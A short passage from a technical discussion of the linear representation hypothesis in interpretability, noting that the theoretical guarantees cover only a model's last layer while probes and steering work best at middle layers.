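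Researchers most need such guarantees for the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the guarantees it reviews for linear concept directions cover only the last layer, and cites a study of a 28-layer model in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15. At that depth, the theorems don't determine whether two ordinary runs with similar but not identical outputs represent the same features. They also barely constrain information that a model represents but hardly uses for its predictions. A probe could find such information in one run but not in another without contradicting any of these results.
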